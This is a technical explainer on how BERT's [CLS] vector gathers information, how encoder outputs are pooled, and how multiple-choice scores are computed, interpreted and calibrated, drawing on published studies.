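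In BERT-base, positions usually take in less from other positions in deeper layers, but [CLS] takes in the most in the last or second-last layer. This agrees with the previous section's studies of search models, in which only the last few layers moved information to [CLS]. Kobayashi and colleagues suggest that the late layers perform a step specific to next-sentence prediction. As their explanation would predict, [CLS] takes in the most in the first layer of RoBERTa, which was trained without that task. But [CLS] also takes in the most in the first layer of BERT-large, which was trained on next-sentence prediction, so the task can't explain the whole pattern, though it may explain part of it.

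Each layer mixes in a modest share from other tokens, and the effect adds up over 12 layers. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) measured this in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, using a method they call Hidden Token Attribution. It calculates how much a hidden vector changes when each input token's starting vector changes slightly, then divides each result by the sum of all of them, so that the tokens' shares sum to 1. They applied it to 408 pairs of sentences from a paraphrase dataset, with an average of 58 tokens per pair. The token at a hidden vector's own position had a median share of 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after layer 6 and 10.7% after layer 12.

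The first-layer figure can be consistent with Kobayashi and colleagues' finding that positions mostly keep their own vector, because the two methods add contributions differently. Suppose a position keeps a vector of length 1 and receives a contribution of length 0.04 from each of 57 other tokens, all at right angles to one another. Adding the lengths, as Brunner and colleagues do with their gradients, gives 2.28 for the other tokens, so the position's own share is 1/3.28, or 30%. Kobayashi and colleagues add the other tokens' vectors first and then measure the length of the sum, which is 0.04 × √57 = 0.30. By their ratio, the other tokens supply 0.30/1.30, or 23%, so the position's own share is 77%.

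Hidden Token Attribution includes the feed-forward blocks, which Kobayashi and colleagues leave out. But they object that a gradient shows how sensitive the output is to a change in a token and ignores the size of the token's vector.

### What [CLS] draws on in a sentence pair

Brunner and colleagues also applied their method to [CLS] alone. [CLS] draws on the whole input, while ordinary tokens draw mostly on their close neighbours, even in the last layer. [CLS] draws most heavily on the tokens around the first [SEP], in the middle of the sentence pair, and the tokens directly before and after that [SEP] contribute the most on average. The second sentence also seems to contribute more than the first.

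They had expected this from next-sentence prediction, because the border between two sentences is a plausible place to look when deciding whether one follows the other. The explanation fits, but they did not test it against a model trained without the task, so the pattern could have another cause, such as the special role of [SEP] in many heads.

One of their examples shows why a large contribution need not come from an informative word. In its first sentence, a pie business "doesn't fit the company's long-term growth strategy", and the second sentence repeats this as a direct quotation. The tokens on either side of the first [SEP] are a full stop and an opening quotation mark. Such tokens can help show whether two stretches of text belong together, but they carry little information about the topic.

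In a multiple-choice input, a pre-trained [CLS] vector therefore probably starts out most sensitive to the end of the question and the beginning of the answer. Fine-tuning can change this, and Brunner and colleagues found signs that it particularly alters the last layer. In the pre-trained model, they trained a simple mapping that could recover 93% of input tokens from their hidden vectors after the last layer. In a separate test, they used distance to match each token's vector before the last layer with its vector after it, and this was much harder in fine-tuned models than in the pre-trained one. They attribute the difference to the training objective, which uses only the [CLS] vector from that layer.

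### From hidden vectors back to words

An attention weight links two positions, but readers easily take it as a link between two words. In *Telling BERT's Full Story*, Pascual, Brunner and Wattenhofer (2020) measured how quickly this reading becomes inaccurate. They ran BERT-base on 1,800 sentence pairs of at most 64 tokens each. For every head, they used Hidden Token Attribution to trace the output back to the hidden vectors entering the layer and to the input tokens, then compared both results with the attention weights.

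Within one layer, attention weights and attributions agree well, with a correlation above 0.7 for all but two heads and above 0.85 for 90% of them. When attributions are traced back to the input tokens, the correlation falls with depth. After four layers it is below 0.5 for most heads, and in the last four layers the median head is below 0.25. A large weight from [CLS] to a word's position in the late layers is therefore poor evidence that the word itself supplied the information.

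The high agreement within a layer can be consistent with the cancellation for [SEP], because a correlation across all tokens can stay high even when one kind of token deviates from the overall trend. Hidden Token Attribution also measures a different quantity from the length of a contribution.

Pascual and colleagues also found that in some of BERT's early heads, tokens draw only on their own text segment. This pattern remains visible when attributions are traced back to the input, but it disappears after layer 4, when information from both segments has mixed. If the segments are a question and an answer, at least those heads would at first process each largely on its own.

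Pascual and colleagues disagree with Clark and colleagues about [SEP]. They found that heads that give most of their weight to [SEP] draw on tokens from across the input, and they conclude that BERT stores general context there. Both views may be partly right. Hidden Token Attribution divides a head's output into shares that sum to 1, so it gives the output's composition but not its size. [SEP] could hold a mixture of the whole text, as Pascual and colleagues found, while contributing only a short vector, as Kobayashi and colleagues found. Heavy attention from [CLS] to [SEP] therefore doesn't necessarily mean that [CLS] takes in nothing, but the attention weight doesn't measure how much it takes in.

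### The [CLS] vector before fine-tuning

Although the [CLS] vector draws on the whole input, BERT's creators warned against using it as a sentence summary without fine-tuning, and Reimers and Gurevych (2019) showed in *Sentence-BERT* how badly it can perform. They used seven collections of sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity in meaning. They encoded the sentences in each pair separately and computed the cosine similarity of the two vectors, which depends on the angle between them. They then correlated these similarities with the human ratings, on a scale where 100 means the two rankings match perfectly.

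| Vector for each sentence | Average score |
|---|---|
| Final [CLS] vector of BERT | 29.2 |
| Mean of BERT's final vectors | 54.8 |
| Mean of GloVe word vectors | 61.3 |
| Sentence-BERT, base size | 74.9 |

GloVe, a method from 2014, gives each word the same vector in every context. Averaging those vectors ignores word order, yet it worked twice as well as BERT's [CLS] vector.

Pre-training does not reward BERT for placing the [CLS] vectors of similar sentences close together. Next-sentence prediction requires only a yes-or-no answer about a pair of sentences, so the vectors for "yes" pairs need only differ from those for "no" pairs in some way that the output layer can detect. Their 768 numbers can otherwise vary for reasons unrelated to meaning, and cosine similarity uses all of them.

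The [CLS] vector can score low on this test and still contain useful information. Reimers and Gurevych also trained simple classifiers on vectors from the unchanged models for seven tasks, such as judging the sentiment of reviews. The [CLS] vector reached an average accuracy of 84.7%, compared with 84.9% for the mean of BERT's final vectors and 81.5% for the mean of GloVe vectors. Unlike cosine similarity, a trained classifier can learn which dimensions matter. The pre-trained [CLS] vector is therefore a reasonable starting point for a classifier, even though it works poorly for comparing texts directly.

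Averaging BERT's vectors also works poorly. Kobayashi and colleagues suggest this is because BERT's layer normalisation largely fixes the vectors' lengths. In older word vectors, length tends to reflect how informative a word is, so rare words count for more in the average, an effect that BERT's normalisation removes.

Sentence-BERT is a BERT model that Reimers and Gurevych fine-tuned on pairs of sentences, with the comparison between their vectors as part of the training. They tried representing each sentence by the mean of the final vectors, by their maximum, and by the [CLS] vector alone. After training on pairs labelled for logical relation, the mean scored 80.8 on a standard similarity test, [CLS] 79.8 and the maximum 79.1. After training on similarity ratings instead, the mean scored 87.4 and [CLS] 86.6, but the maximum only 69.9. Fine-tuning reduced the gap between the mean and [CLS]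 from about 26 points to about 1.

### Encoders without next-sentence prediction

RoBERTa and many later encoders, including ModernBERT, are pretrained without next-sentence prediction, the task that trains the final [CLS] vector in BERT. There is therefore even less reason to use their [CLS] vector directly as a summary than there is with BERT's. The vector is still not random, because trained layers compute it using trained representations of the words.

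The change also limits how far the measurements above apply. The focus on the border between two sentences, the broad attention in the last layer and the late peak in how much [CLS] takes in all come from models trained on next-sentence prediction, and researchers linked each pattern to that task. RoBERTa's early peak suggests that at least one of these patterns does not carry over, so an analyst working with a newer encoder should measure them again.

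Such a model has to learn more during fine-tuning about what [CLS] should collect. RoBERTa's results suggest that this is no obstacle with many labelled examples. With only a few hundred or a few thousand, the model has less opportunity to learn this, which gives some reason to try a readout that uses the other positions directly.

### Four ways to read out the final layer

A classifier needs one vector, but the encoder produces one per token. A developer can use the [CLS] vector, average all the final vectors, or take their maximum, which keeps the largest number in each dimension. For the vectors (2, 0), (0, 1) and (1, −1), the mean is (1, 0) and the maximum is (2, 1). A fourth option, learned pooling, takes a weighted sum of the vectors, using weights that a small trained component computes for each input, much as an attention head does.

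Brothers (2025), in *Robust Noise Attenuation via Adaptive Pooling of Transformer Outputs*, analysed which option works best when only some of the vectors matter. He defines the ideal summary as the average of only the relevant vectors. The ordinary mean achieves this if every vector is relevant, or if the irrelevant ones have the same average as the relevant ones. The maximum achieves it only if there is a single relevant vector and it has the largest value in every dimension. Attention can come close for any number of relevant vectors if they match the query clearly better than the rest do.

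Suppose 4 of 100 vectors are relevant. The mean gives them 4% of the total weight. If their matches with the query are all higher than the others by the same margin M, a softmax gives them

4 / (4 + 96 e^(−M))

which is 69% for a margin of 4 and 94% for a margin of 6. The result depends on the query. Brothers recommends taking it from a vector that is known to be relevant, because relevant vectors are likely to resemble one another. In his framework, [CLS] is also a form of attention pooling, but its query comes from a learned token that starts out the same for every input.

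He tested the options on sets of 128 vectors, where the network had to predict the average of the vectors nearest to a marked one. His attention pooling had by far the lowest error when between 3% and 25% of the vectors mattered. [CLS] did slightly worse than the mean at every noise level. He also added irrelevant objects to a simulated game of tag without changing its rules. The average reward fell by 77% with the mean, 70% with [CLS], 61% with the maximum and 51% with attention pooling.

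The gap was also clear on real images. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, [CLS] reached 84.5% accuracy, the mean 87.2%, the maximum 87.7% and the best version of attention pooling 88.0%. The spread over five training runs was between 0.2 and 0.4 points. Taking the query for attention pooling from a corner of the picture, where the main object rarely is, lowered accuracy by about one point on CIFAR-10 and by 4 points on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes.

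Brothers did not test text, and his networks were not pre-trained, so they had to learn from the task's data alone how to represent the input and how to collect the relevant parts at one position. A pre-trained BERT has already learned much of this, and its [CLS] query depends on the text from the second layer on. His results are a good reason to test other readouts when most of the input is irrelevant, as in a long passage with one useful sentence, but they do not show that [CLS] fails there.

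### Pooling compared on text

*MaxPoolBERT* (Behrendt, Wagner and Harmeling, 2025) compares readouts on text, using BERT-base and the nine tasks of GLUE, a common set of language tests. The baseline applies a linear layer to the final [CLS] vector. One alternative takes the maximum of the [CLS] vectors from the last three layers. Another adds a new attention layer that lets [CLS] draw on all the final vectors once more. The third, called MaxPoolBERT, takes the maximum over the last three layers at every position and then applies the new attention layer.

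Each version was trained three times per task, with different random seeds. The average score was 79.6 for the baseline and 80.0, 80.7 and 80.9 for the three alternatives. The table compares the baseline with MaxPoolBERT and gives the standard deviation over the three runs after each score.

| Task | Training examples | [CLS] | MaxPoolBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| WNLI (pronouns) | 634 | 49.8 ± 5.9 | 55.4 ± 4.3 |
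| RTE (does one text imply another?) | 2,500 | 63.4 ± 1.8 | 66.1 ± 2.0 |
| MRPC (paraphrases in news) | 3,700 | 82.4 ± 2.4 | 86.0 ± 2.2 |
| STS-B (similarity) | 5,750 | 88.5 ± 0.3 | 88.2 ± 0.5 |
| CoLA (grammar) | 8,500 | 53.6 ± 6.3 | 55.4 ± 4.2 |
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 67,000 | 92.6 ± 0.2 | 92.7 ± 0.4 |
| QNLI (does a text answer a question?) | 105,000 | 91.0 ± 0.2 | 90.7 ± 0.5 |
| QQP (duplicate questions) | 364,000 | 90.7 ± 0.1 | 90.7 ± 0.1 |
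| MNLI (logical relation) | 393,000 | 84.3 ± 0.2 | 83.8 ± 0.4 |

(The scores are accuracies, except for STS-B and CoLA, which use correlations multiplied by 100.)

All gains of more than a point were on tasks with fewer than 10,000 training examples. On the larger tasks, [CLS] was as good or slightly better. This fits the idea that fine-tuning with enough data can train the [CLS] vector to collect the information a task needs. Behrendt and colleagues also cite earlier work in which classifying from a different token's final vector changed accuracy only slightly, because attention has by then mixed information from the whole text into every token's vector.

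The evidence for the gains on small tasks is weaker than the averages suggest. With only three runs per version, none of the nine differences exceeds twice its standard error. More than a third of the average improvement comes from WNLI, where the baseline does no better than guessing between the two labels. The paper's appendix also shows how much results can vary. Taking the maximum over just one layer changes nothing, so the version of MaxPoolBERT that does this should be the same model as the one with only the new attention layer. Yet the two scored 63.2 and 65.0 on RTE, a difference of 1.8 points, compared with a reported gain of 2.6.

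A newer comparison gives larger gains but has no measure of spread. Ekanayake and de Silva (2026), in *HelaBERT*, trained two encoders for Sinhala, a language of Sri Lanka, only to predict masked words. One has 23 million parameters and the other 110 million. Their "dual pooling" scores each token by comparing its final vector with the [CLS] vector, then uses these scores to form two weighted averages of the tokens, one with a softmax and one with a function that spreads the weight more evenly. A small network computes the classification from both averages. The next table shows the change relative to a linear layer on [CLS], in points of macro-F1, which averages a measure of accuracy over all classes.

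| Task | Training examples | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 2,049 | +3.9 | +5.6 |
| News category | 2,596 | +3.1 | +0.1 |
| Writing style | 10,008 | +0.5 | 0.0 |
| News source | 18,280 | −0.3 | −0.3 |

Ekanayake and de Silva attribute the pattern to the texts. Sentiment often depends on a few decisive words, which pooling can pick out, while headlines in the news-source task have only about eight words. On writing style, [CLS] already scores above 95, which leaves little room for improvement. But the gains also appear only on the two tasks with the fewest training examples, as in the GLUE comparison, so the amount of training data may also explain the pattern. Four tasks are too few to separate these explanations.

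The size of the gains is uncertain too. Ekanayake and de Silva trained each version with five seeds and reported only the best run, chosen by its score on the test set, which favours methods whose results vary widely. The sentiment test has only 513 sentences, so an accuracy of about 66% has a sampling error of around 2 points. Dual pooling also adds a hidden layer and up to 2.4 million parameters, so part of any gain could come from the larger classifier. A fairer test would give the [CLS] vector a classifier of the same size, choose settings on separate validation data and report the average over all seeds.

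None of these studies tested multiple-choice questions. The closest task is QNLI, where the model predicts whether a text answers a question. MaxPoolBERT scored 0.2 points below plain [CLS] on it. The best alternative, the maximum of the last three [CLS] vectors, scored 0.2 points above plain [CLS], which is within the spread between runs. [CLS] is therefore still a sound default for scoring answers when there is plenty of training data. With a few thousand training questions or fewer, a developer has reason to try learned pooling as well, but would need more than three seeds to detect a gain of 2 or 3 points.

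The choice of summary also determines where an explanation of the score has to start. In MaxPoolBERT, the new attention layer adds another set of weights between the encoder and the classifier. In dual pooling, the classifier does not receive the [CLS] vector, which only helps to weight the other tokens. An analyst who treated the final [CLS] vector as the summary behind the score would therefore be examining the wrong vector.

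## Turning the [CLS] vector into a score for each answer

The output layer that turns each option's final [CLS] vector into a score is the smallest part of the model. Devlin and colleagues introduced it for SWAG, a dataset of 113,000 examples in which a model must pick the most plausible of four continuations of a sentence.

### One learned vector for every option

The procedure has four steps:

1. Pack the question with each option into a separate input, so four options give four inputs.
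2. Run the encoder on each input and keep the final [CLS] vector, C_k for option k.
3. Compute the option score as a dot product, s_k = w · C_k, where w is a learned vector of 768 numbers.
4. Turn the scores into option probabilities with a softmax, p_k = exp(s_k) / (sum of exp(s_j) over all options j), and pick the option with the highest probability.

Fine-tuning minimises the cross-entropy loss, −log p, where p is the predicted probability of the correct option. The loss is 0.11 when p is 0.9 and 2.3 when p is 0.1. Each training step adjusts both w and the encoder.

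The same w scores every option. A classifier with fixed labels has a separate vector for each label, because a label such as "contradiction" means the same thing in every input. "Option 2" means something different in every question, so a separate vector for it could only learn how often the right answer comes second. The shared w has to respond to features of the [CLS] vector that indicate an option fits its question. Because w is shared, a model trained on four options can also score three or ten without new parameters.

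When a question comes with a passage to read, developers arrange the passage, question and option in different ways. *Mixture of Experts for Biomedical Question Answering* (Dai, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) places the passage and question before the first [SEP] and the option after it. *Beyond English-Only Reading Comprehension* (Hardalov, Koychev and Nakov, 2019), which tested BERT on Bulgarian school exams, places only the passage before the first [SEP] and joins the question to the option after it. The equations for the score are the same for both layouts, but a fine-tuned model needs the layout it was trained on.

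### The extra layer in the released code

The released code has a layer that the four steps leave out. Hugging Face hosts a copy of Google's original program, in which a block named "pooler" takes the final [CLS] vector and prepares it for classification. According to Hugging Face's *Source code for transformers.modeling_bert*, the pooler applies a linear layer and then the tanh function, which squeezes every number into the range from −1 to 1:

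h_k = tanh(C_k W_P + b_P)

s_k = w · h_k + b

W_P has 768 rows and 768 columns, so the pooler has 590,592 parameters, 769 times as many as w. Fine-tuning starts from the values these parameters learned during next-sentence prediction. *Merge pull request #96 from rodgzilla/multiple-choice-code*, of which GitLink hosts a copy, added multiple choice to Hugging Face's library, with SWAG as its example. The class it added computes one score per option and applies a softmax across the scores.

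Because of the tanh, the score is not a fixed weighted sum of the numbers in the [CLS] vector. Raising an input to the tanh from 0 to 1 raises its output by 0.76, but raising the input from 2 to 4 raises the output by less than 0.04. The same change in the [CLS] vector can therefore change the score a lot for one option and very little for another. Multiplying C_k by w directly, as the published description suggests, will not reproduce the score of a model with a pooler.

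The tanh also limits how large a score can get. It keeps every number in h_k between -1 and 1, so apart from b, the score cannot exceed the sum of the absolute values in w. This sum is about 12 with the library's default starting weights, and training can change it. Hardalov and colleagues call the scores "unbounded numbers", which is right in the sense that they can fall outside the range from 0 to 1.

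Several later encoders keep an extra layer but change its details. RoBERTa's version in Hugging Face's library still uses tanh, although RoBERTa was not pretrained on next-sentence prediction, the task that trains this layer in BERT. Microsoft's *Source code for DeBERTa.deberta.pooling* (2019) defines a pooler for DeBERTa that also starts from the [CLS] vector but lets the developer choose the activation function. For ModernBERT, Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* lists GELU as the default, which does not flatten out for large positive inputs as tanh does.

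### What training fixes and what it leaves open

The loss determines what a score can mean. For a question whose correct option is y, it equals

loss = −s_y + log(sum of exp(s_j) over all options j)

The derivative of this with respect to one option's score is

gradient for option k = p_k − y_k

where y_k is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. Training moves each score against its gradient. It therefore raises the correct option's score by an amount proportional to the probability still missing from it, and lowers each wrong option's score in proportion to the probability that option has. The table works this out for four options, of which A is correct.

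| Option | Score | exp(score) | Probability | Gradient | Probability without B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 7.39 | 0.64 | −0.36 | 0.84 |
| B | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 | 0.24 | |
| C | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| D | −1 | 0.37 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.04 |

Adding 10 to every score multiplies each exponential and their sum by about 22,000, so the probabilities and the loss stay the same. Training therefore determines the differences between the scores for one question's answers, but not their overall level.

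The gradients of the loss with respect to a question's scores always sum to zero, so the loss never pushes all the scores up or down together. The scores can still drift together as a side effect, since all options share the same parameters. The bias b adds the same number to every score, so its gradient equals this sum, which is zero, and the loss doesn't train it.

The gradient for w is the sum of (p_k − y_k) h_k over the options. Anything the four pooled vectors share, such as information about the question's topic, cancels out of this sum, so w is trained only on the differences between them.

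### How to read a difference between scores

Dividing one option's probability by another's removes the shared sum, which leaves

s_a − s_b = log(p_a / p_b)

The difference between two scores is thus the logarithm of the odds between the two options, whatever the other options are.

| Difference in score | Odds | Leader's probability if there are only two options |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
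| 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 7.4 to 1 | 88% |
| 3 | 20 to 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 148 to 1 | 99.3% |

A single score can't be interpreted this way. A score of 0 doesn't mark the border between right and wrong, so option C in the example isn't "neutral". Scores from different questions may also be on different scales. Suppose the options of a second question score 7.0, 7.0, 6.9 and 6.8. The best score is far above the 2 in the first question, but the highest probability is only 0.27, barely more than the 0.25 of a random guess. A developer who kept only answers with a score above 5 would keep all four answers to the second question and discard the best answer to the first, even though the first question has a clearer best answer.

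This matters whenever a system combines several sets of scores. Hardalov and colleagues retrieved several Wikipedia passages for each exam question and scored all answers with each passage. They applied the softmax to each passage's scores separately and added up each answer's probabilities across passages. An invented example with two answers shows why picking the highest raw score could go wrong.

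| | Score of A | Score of B | Probability of A | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passage 1 | 9.0 | 8.9 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| Passage 2 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Sum of probabilities | | | 0.57 | 1.43 |

A has the highest raw score, but only because the scores for the first passage are high. The answers score nearly the same with that passage, while B scores clearly highest with the second, so B has the highest total when the probabilities are added. Hardalov and colleagues found that passages that explain the answer tend to give it a higher probability, while general passages spread the probability across the options.

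### Yes/no outputs, where zero has a meaning

A developer can also train an encoder to judge each question-answer pair alone, as right or wrong. The model then has one output per pair, and a function called the sigmoid turns it into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−s))

The gradient is again p − y, but p now depends only on that option's own score. Adding 10 to the score changes both the probability and the loss, so training also determines the score's absolute level. A score of zero means even odds, a positive score means the answer is more likely right than wrong, and scores from different questions are on the same scale.

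If a sigmoid model gives four options scores of −2, −3, −4 and −5, their probabilities of being right are 0.12, 0.05, 0.02 and 0.01, so all four are probably wrong. If a softmax model gives the same scores, the probabilities are 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. These match the earlier table because the scores differ by the same amounts. Applying a sigmoid to a softmax model's scores is therefore a mistake, although the software will return plausible numbers between 0 and 1.

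Even in a sigmoid model, the probabilities depend on the share of correct pairs in the training data. If one in four training pairs was correct, the best output for a pair with no evidence either way is 0.25, which corresponds to a score of −1.1.

Some yes/no classifiers use two outputs and a softmax instead of one output and a sigmoid. BERT's next-sentence predictor works this way in Hugging Face's code. The difference between the two outputs is equivalent to the score given to a sigmoid, so a difference of zero means even odds. Either output alone has no fixed meaning.

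### When every option is wrong

Softmax probabilities sum to 1 even if none of the listed answers is right. For "what do cats drink?" with the options "petrol", "paint", "glue" and "ink", the model divides 100% among four wrong answers, and one of them could easily get 64%. An option's probability estimates how likely that option is to be right, assuming that exactly one of the listed options is right.

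The same reading explains why removing an option raises the probabilities of the others. Removing B from the earlier table leaves a total of 0.76, so A's probability rises from 0.64 to 0.64/0.76 = 0.84, which is the correct update on learning that B is wrong. A's score is still 2 and A is no better an answer than before, so comparing probabilities between questions with different numbers of options can mislead.

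One remedy is to give "no answer" a score of its own. Devlin and colleagues did this for SQuAD 2.0, a dataset of questions about passages, some of which have no answer in the passage. Their model scores each stretch of text by adding two dot products: a learned start vector with the final vector of the stretch's first token, and a learned end vector with the final vector of its last token. To score "no answer", it uses the [CLS] vector in place of both token vectors. The model gives an answer only if the best stretch's score exceeds the "no answer" score by more than a threshold, which they chose on separate data. The threshold applies to the difference between two scores for the same question, so their overall level does not matter.

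### Calibration

The odds in the formula above are the model's own, and they can be wrong. A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it is right, so that about 70 of 100 answers with a probability of 0.7 are correct. The most common measure, according to the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), is the expected calibration error. To compute it, an analyst sorts the chosen answers into bins by their probability, takes the gap between average probability and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of answers. Here is an invented example with 100 questions and three bins:

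| Answers in the bin | Average probability | Correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 95% | 42 (84%) | 11 points |
| 30 | 75% | 21 (70%) | 5 points |
| 20 | 45% | 10 (50%) | 5 points |

The error is 0.5 × 11 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.2 × 5 = 8 percentage points. The model is overconfident in the first two bins and underconfident in the third, but gaps in either direction add to the error.

A model with a low calibration error isn't necessarily useful. For example, a model that gives each of four options 25% and is right a quarter of the time has an error of zero. Small test sets also inflate the error. In a bin of ten answers with a true accuracy of 80%, the measured accuracy typically differs from the true accuracy by about 10 points through chance alone.

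The training loss encourages overconfidence. Even when the model already answers a training question correctly, the gradient is zero only if the correct option's probability is exactly 1, which would require an infinite difference in scores. Repeated passes over the same questions can therefore keep widening the score differences after accuracy on new questions has stopped improving.

### Temperature scaling

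The usual correction divides all scores by one number, the temperature T, before the softmax:

p_k = exp(s_k / T) / (sum of exp(s_j / T) over all options j)

With T = 2, the scores 2, 1, 0 and −1 give probabilities of 0.46, 0.28, 0.17 and 0.10. With T = 0.5, the first option gets 0.86. Changing T doesn't change the order of the options, so accuracy stays the same. A developer chooses the T that gives the lowest loss on labelled questions held out from training. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) compared this method with more elaborate corrections and found that it was often the most effective.

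A temperature scales all differences by the same factor, so no single value can correct a model that is overconfident about history questions and underconfident about biology questions. In *Small Heads, Strong Decisions*, Rastogi and Saravia (2026) fitted an additional temperature for each type of question, but they note that the same problem remains within a type. They studied left-to-right models, not encoders. With the added temperatures, the average error was about 3 points on test questions from the training sources and 6 to 8 points on five other sources.

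For a yes/no output, a temperature also cannot change which score means even odds, because zero divided by any T is still zero. *Team DACTYL at PAN 2026* (2026) fitted a temperature of 2.15 to a ModernBERT-large model that detects AI-written text, which turns a stated 99% into 89%. Training had rewarded the model for ranking AI-written texts above human ones, and a ranking stays the same if all scores shift by the same amount, so a score of zero need not have meant even odds. The paper then applied a second calibration method that does more than rescale the scores.

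### How well calibrated fine-tuned encoders are

Recent results range from good to poor, even on data that resembles the training set. *Error Detection for PET/CT Radiology Reports* (2026) tested BERT models that estimate whether a medical report contains an inconsistency. Models with six or more layers had errors of about 3 points, while one with four layers had an error of 16.5. The four-layer model also gave the fewest extreme probabilities, with 39% of its predictions in the lowest and highest bins, compared with 80% to 98% for the other models tested. Very high probabilities therefore do not prove that a model is overconfident, since a model that is nearly always right should produce them.

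In *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification*, Piccolo, De Nicolò and colleagues (2026) found much larger calibration errors. They fine-tuned two multilingual encoders to label social-media posts as joy, sadness, anger or fear, using ten datasets in five languages. They tested each model on its own dataset and on the others. The table gives the errors in percentage points.

| Test data | No correction | Temperature from the training dataset | Temperature from the test dataset |
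|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset as in training | 12.9 to 13.4 | | 4.7 to 5.2 |
| Other datasets | 19.5 to 22.6 | 10 to 12 | 5.9 |

The average temperature for the encoders was 2.8, so their score differences were almost three times too large. Dividing the scores by 2.8 lowers a probability of 99% to 72%, if the other three labels share the remainder equally. Piccolo and colleagues gave some classes more weight in the loss, which could have distorted the probabilities, but removing this effect did not change the calibration.

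A temperature from the training dataset removes only about half of the calibration error on other datasets. It corrects the model's overconfidence on familiar texts, but on unfamiliar texts accuracy falls more than confidence does. A better correction requires labelled examples from the new domain, which developers reusing a model often do not have.

Piccolo and colleagues also tested three decision models that had no training on these datasets. These models had lower uncorrected errors, at about 9 to 10 points, but the advantage disappeared on the encoders' own datasets once each model had its own temperature. This fits a warning in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) that differences in overall confidence can hide other differences in calibration. Comparing two models' uncorrected errors may mostly show which one needs the larger temperature.

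Both recent encoder studies used fixed labels rather than multiple-choice questions, so the closest evidence for the layer described here is older. In *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, Desai and Durrett (2020) trained BERT and RoBERTa on SWAG and tested them on SWAG and HellaSWAG, averaging the calibration errors over five training runs. HellaSWAG has the same form as SWAG but is harder, and BERT's accuracy fell from 79% on SWAG to 34% on HellaSWAG.

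| Model and method | SWAG | HellaSWAG |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 2.5 | 12.6 |
| BERT, temperature from SWAG | 0.9 | 12.8 |
| BERT, label smoothing | 10.0 | 5.7 |
| RoBERTa | 1.8 | 11.9 |
| RoBERTa, temperature from SWAG | 0.8 | 11.2 |
| RoBERTa, label smoothing | 8.8 | 2.1 |

The temperature from SWAG barely changed the error on HellaSWAG because the best temperatures for the two datasets are very different. For BERT, they were 0.99 on SWAG and 3.61 on HellaSWAG. A temperature of 0.99 changes a four-option probability by at most 0.4 points, so it cannot by itself explain the drop in error on SWAG from 2.5 to 0.9. The five runs may have needed different temperatures that average about 1.

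Label smoothing changes the training targets. Desai and Durrett used 0.9 for the correct option and 0.033 for each of the other three, instead of 1 and 0. The gradient then reaches zero when the correct option has a probability of 0.9, which means its score is 3.3 higher than each of the others, so training no longer keeps increasing the difference. This improved calibration on HellaSWAG, where the models had been overconfident, but made it much worse on SWAG. *Calibration Meets Explanation* (2022) later used explanations of the model's predictions to adjust its confidence during training, and reached a calibration error of 2.1 points for BERT on HellaSWAG.

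*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* cites Desai and Durrett as finding that fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa are well calibrated. Their results support this on three tasks with large training sets, when the test data resembles the training data. Piccolo and colleagues found calibration errors of about 13 points, so not every fine-tuned encoder is well calibrated. Several of their datasets had fewer than 1,500 training texts, and people often disagree about emotions. Either factor may explain the difference, but the study does not establish whether either did. A developer who wants to treat a score of 0.8 from a [CLS] classifier as an 80% chance therefore has to check this on labelled questions like those the model will face.

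## Scoring the answers separately or together

The method in the previous section is called per-option scoring. When the model scores "milk", its input contains no other answer, so the score can't depend on the other answers or their order. The other answers matter only in the softmax afterwards.

Joint scoring puts the question and all its options into one input and computes every score in a single pass. The shared output layer can compute only one score from the [CLS] vector, so joint scorers place a marker token in front of each option and compute that option's score from the marker's final vector:

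[CLS] what do cats drink? [SEP] [OPT] milk [OPT] petrol [OPT] paint

Unless the model blocks it, the tokens of "milk" and "petrol" attend to each other like any other words in the input. This lets the model compare the options, which is necessary for an option such as "both of the above", whose meaning depends on the rest of the list. But an option's score can then also depend on which other options are in the list and on its position among them.

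### Two earlier designs

In *Option Comparison Network for Multiple-choice Reading Comprehension*, Ran, Li and colleagues (2019) kept the separate passes, in which BERT encodes the article and question with one option at a time. They added an attention layer that then compares each option with every other option, word by word, and further layers that combine the result with the article before computing a score.

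On RACE, a collection of English exams for school students, the network based on BERT-base answered 66.8% of questions correctly, against 65.2% for plain BERT-base. Without the comparison layer it reached 66.1%, so less than half of the gain came from comparing options. Ran and colleagues don't report how much the results varied between training runs, so the comparison layer's 0.7-point gain is uncertain. Unlike plain per-option scoring, the comparison layer has a separate block of weights for each rival option, so a network trained on four options cannot score five, and swapping two rivals can change a score.

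*Zero-Shot Learners for Natural Language Understanding via a Unified Multiple Choice Perspective* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduces UniMC, a model that encodes all options in one pass but keeps them separate. A marker in front of each option works like the mask token in BERT's pre-training, and the model predicts "yes" or "no" at that position. Each option's score is the logit for "yes", and a softmax compares these logits across the options.

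UniMC separates the options with an attention mask. Before the softmax in each attention head, it sets the attention score between tokens of different options to minus infinity. The exponential of minus infinity is zero, so these tokens give each other no weight. UniMC also changes the segment and position numbers to distinguish the options from the rest of the text.

Yang and colleagues tested both measures on tasks the model had not trained on. Average accuracy was 78.6% with both, 78.0% with the mask alone, and only 39.1% with the new numbering alone, barely above the 38.4% expected from guessing. UniMC evidently needed the mask, but joint scoring in general does not require one, since the newer models described below work without it.

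As the paper describes it, the mask blocks only direct attention between options. The question's tokens can still attend to every option, and every option can attend to the question. From the second layer on, information about "petrol" can reach "milk" through "drink", so UniMC's score for each option is not strictly independent of the other options.

A stricter mask could close this route by stopping the question from attending to the options. But in per-option scoring, the question's tokens attend to the option, and in the search models discussed earlier, such tokens collected much of the evidence before it reached [CLS]. Per-option scoring therefore both isolates the options and processes the question afresh with each one.

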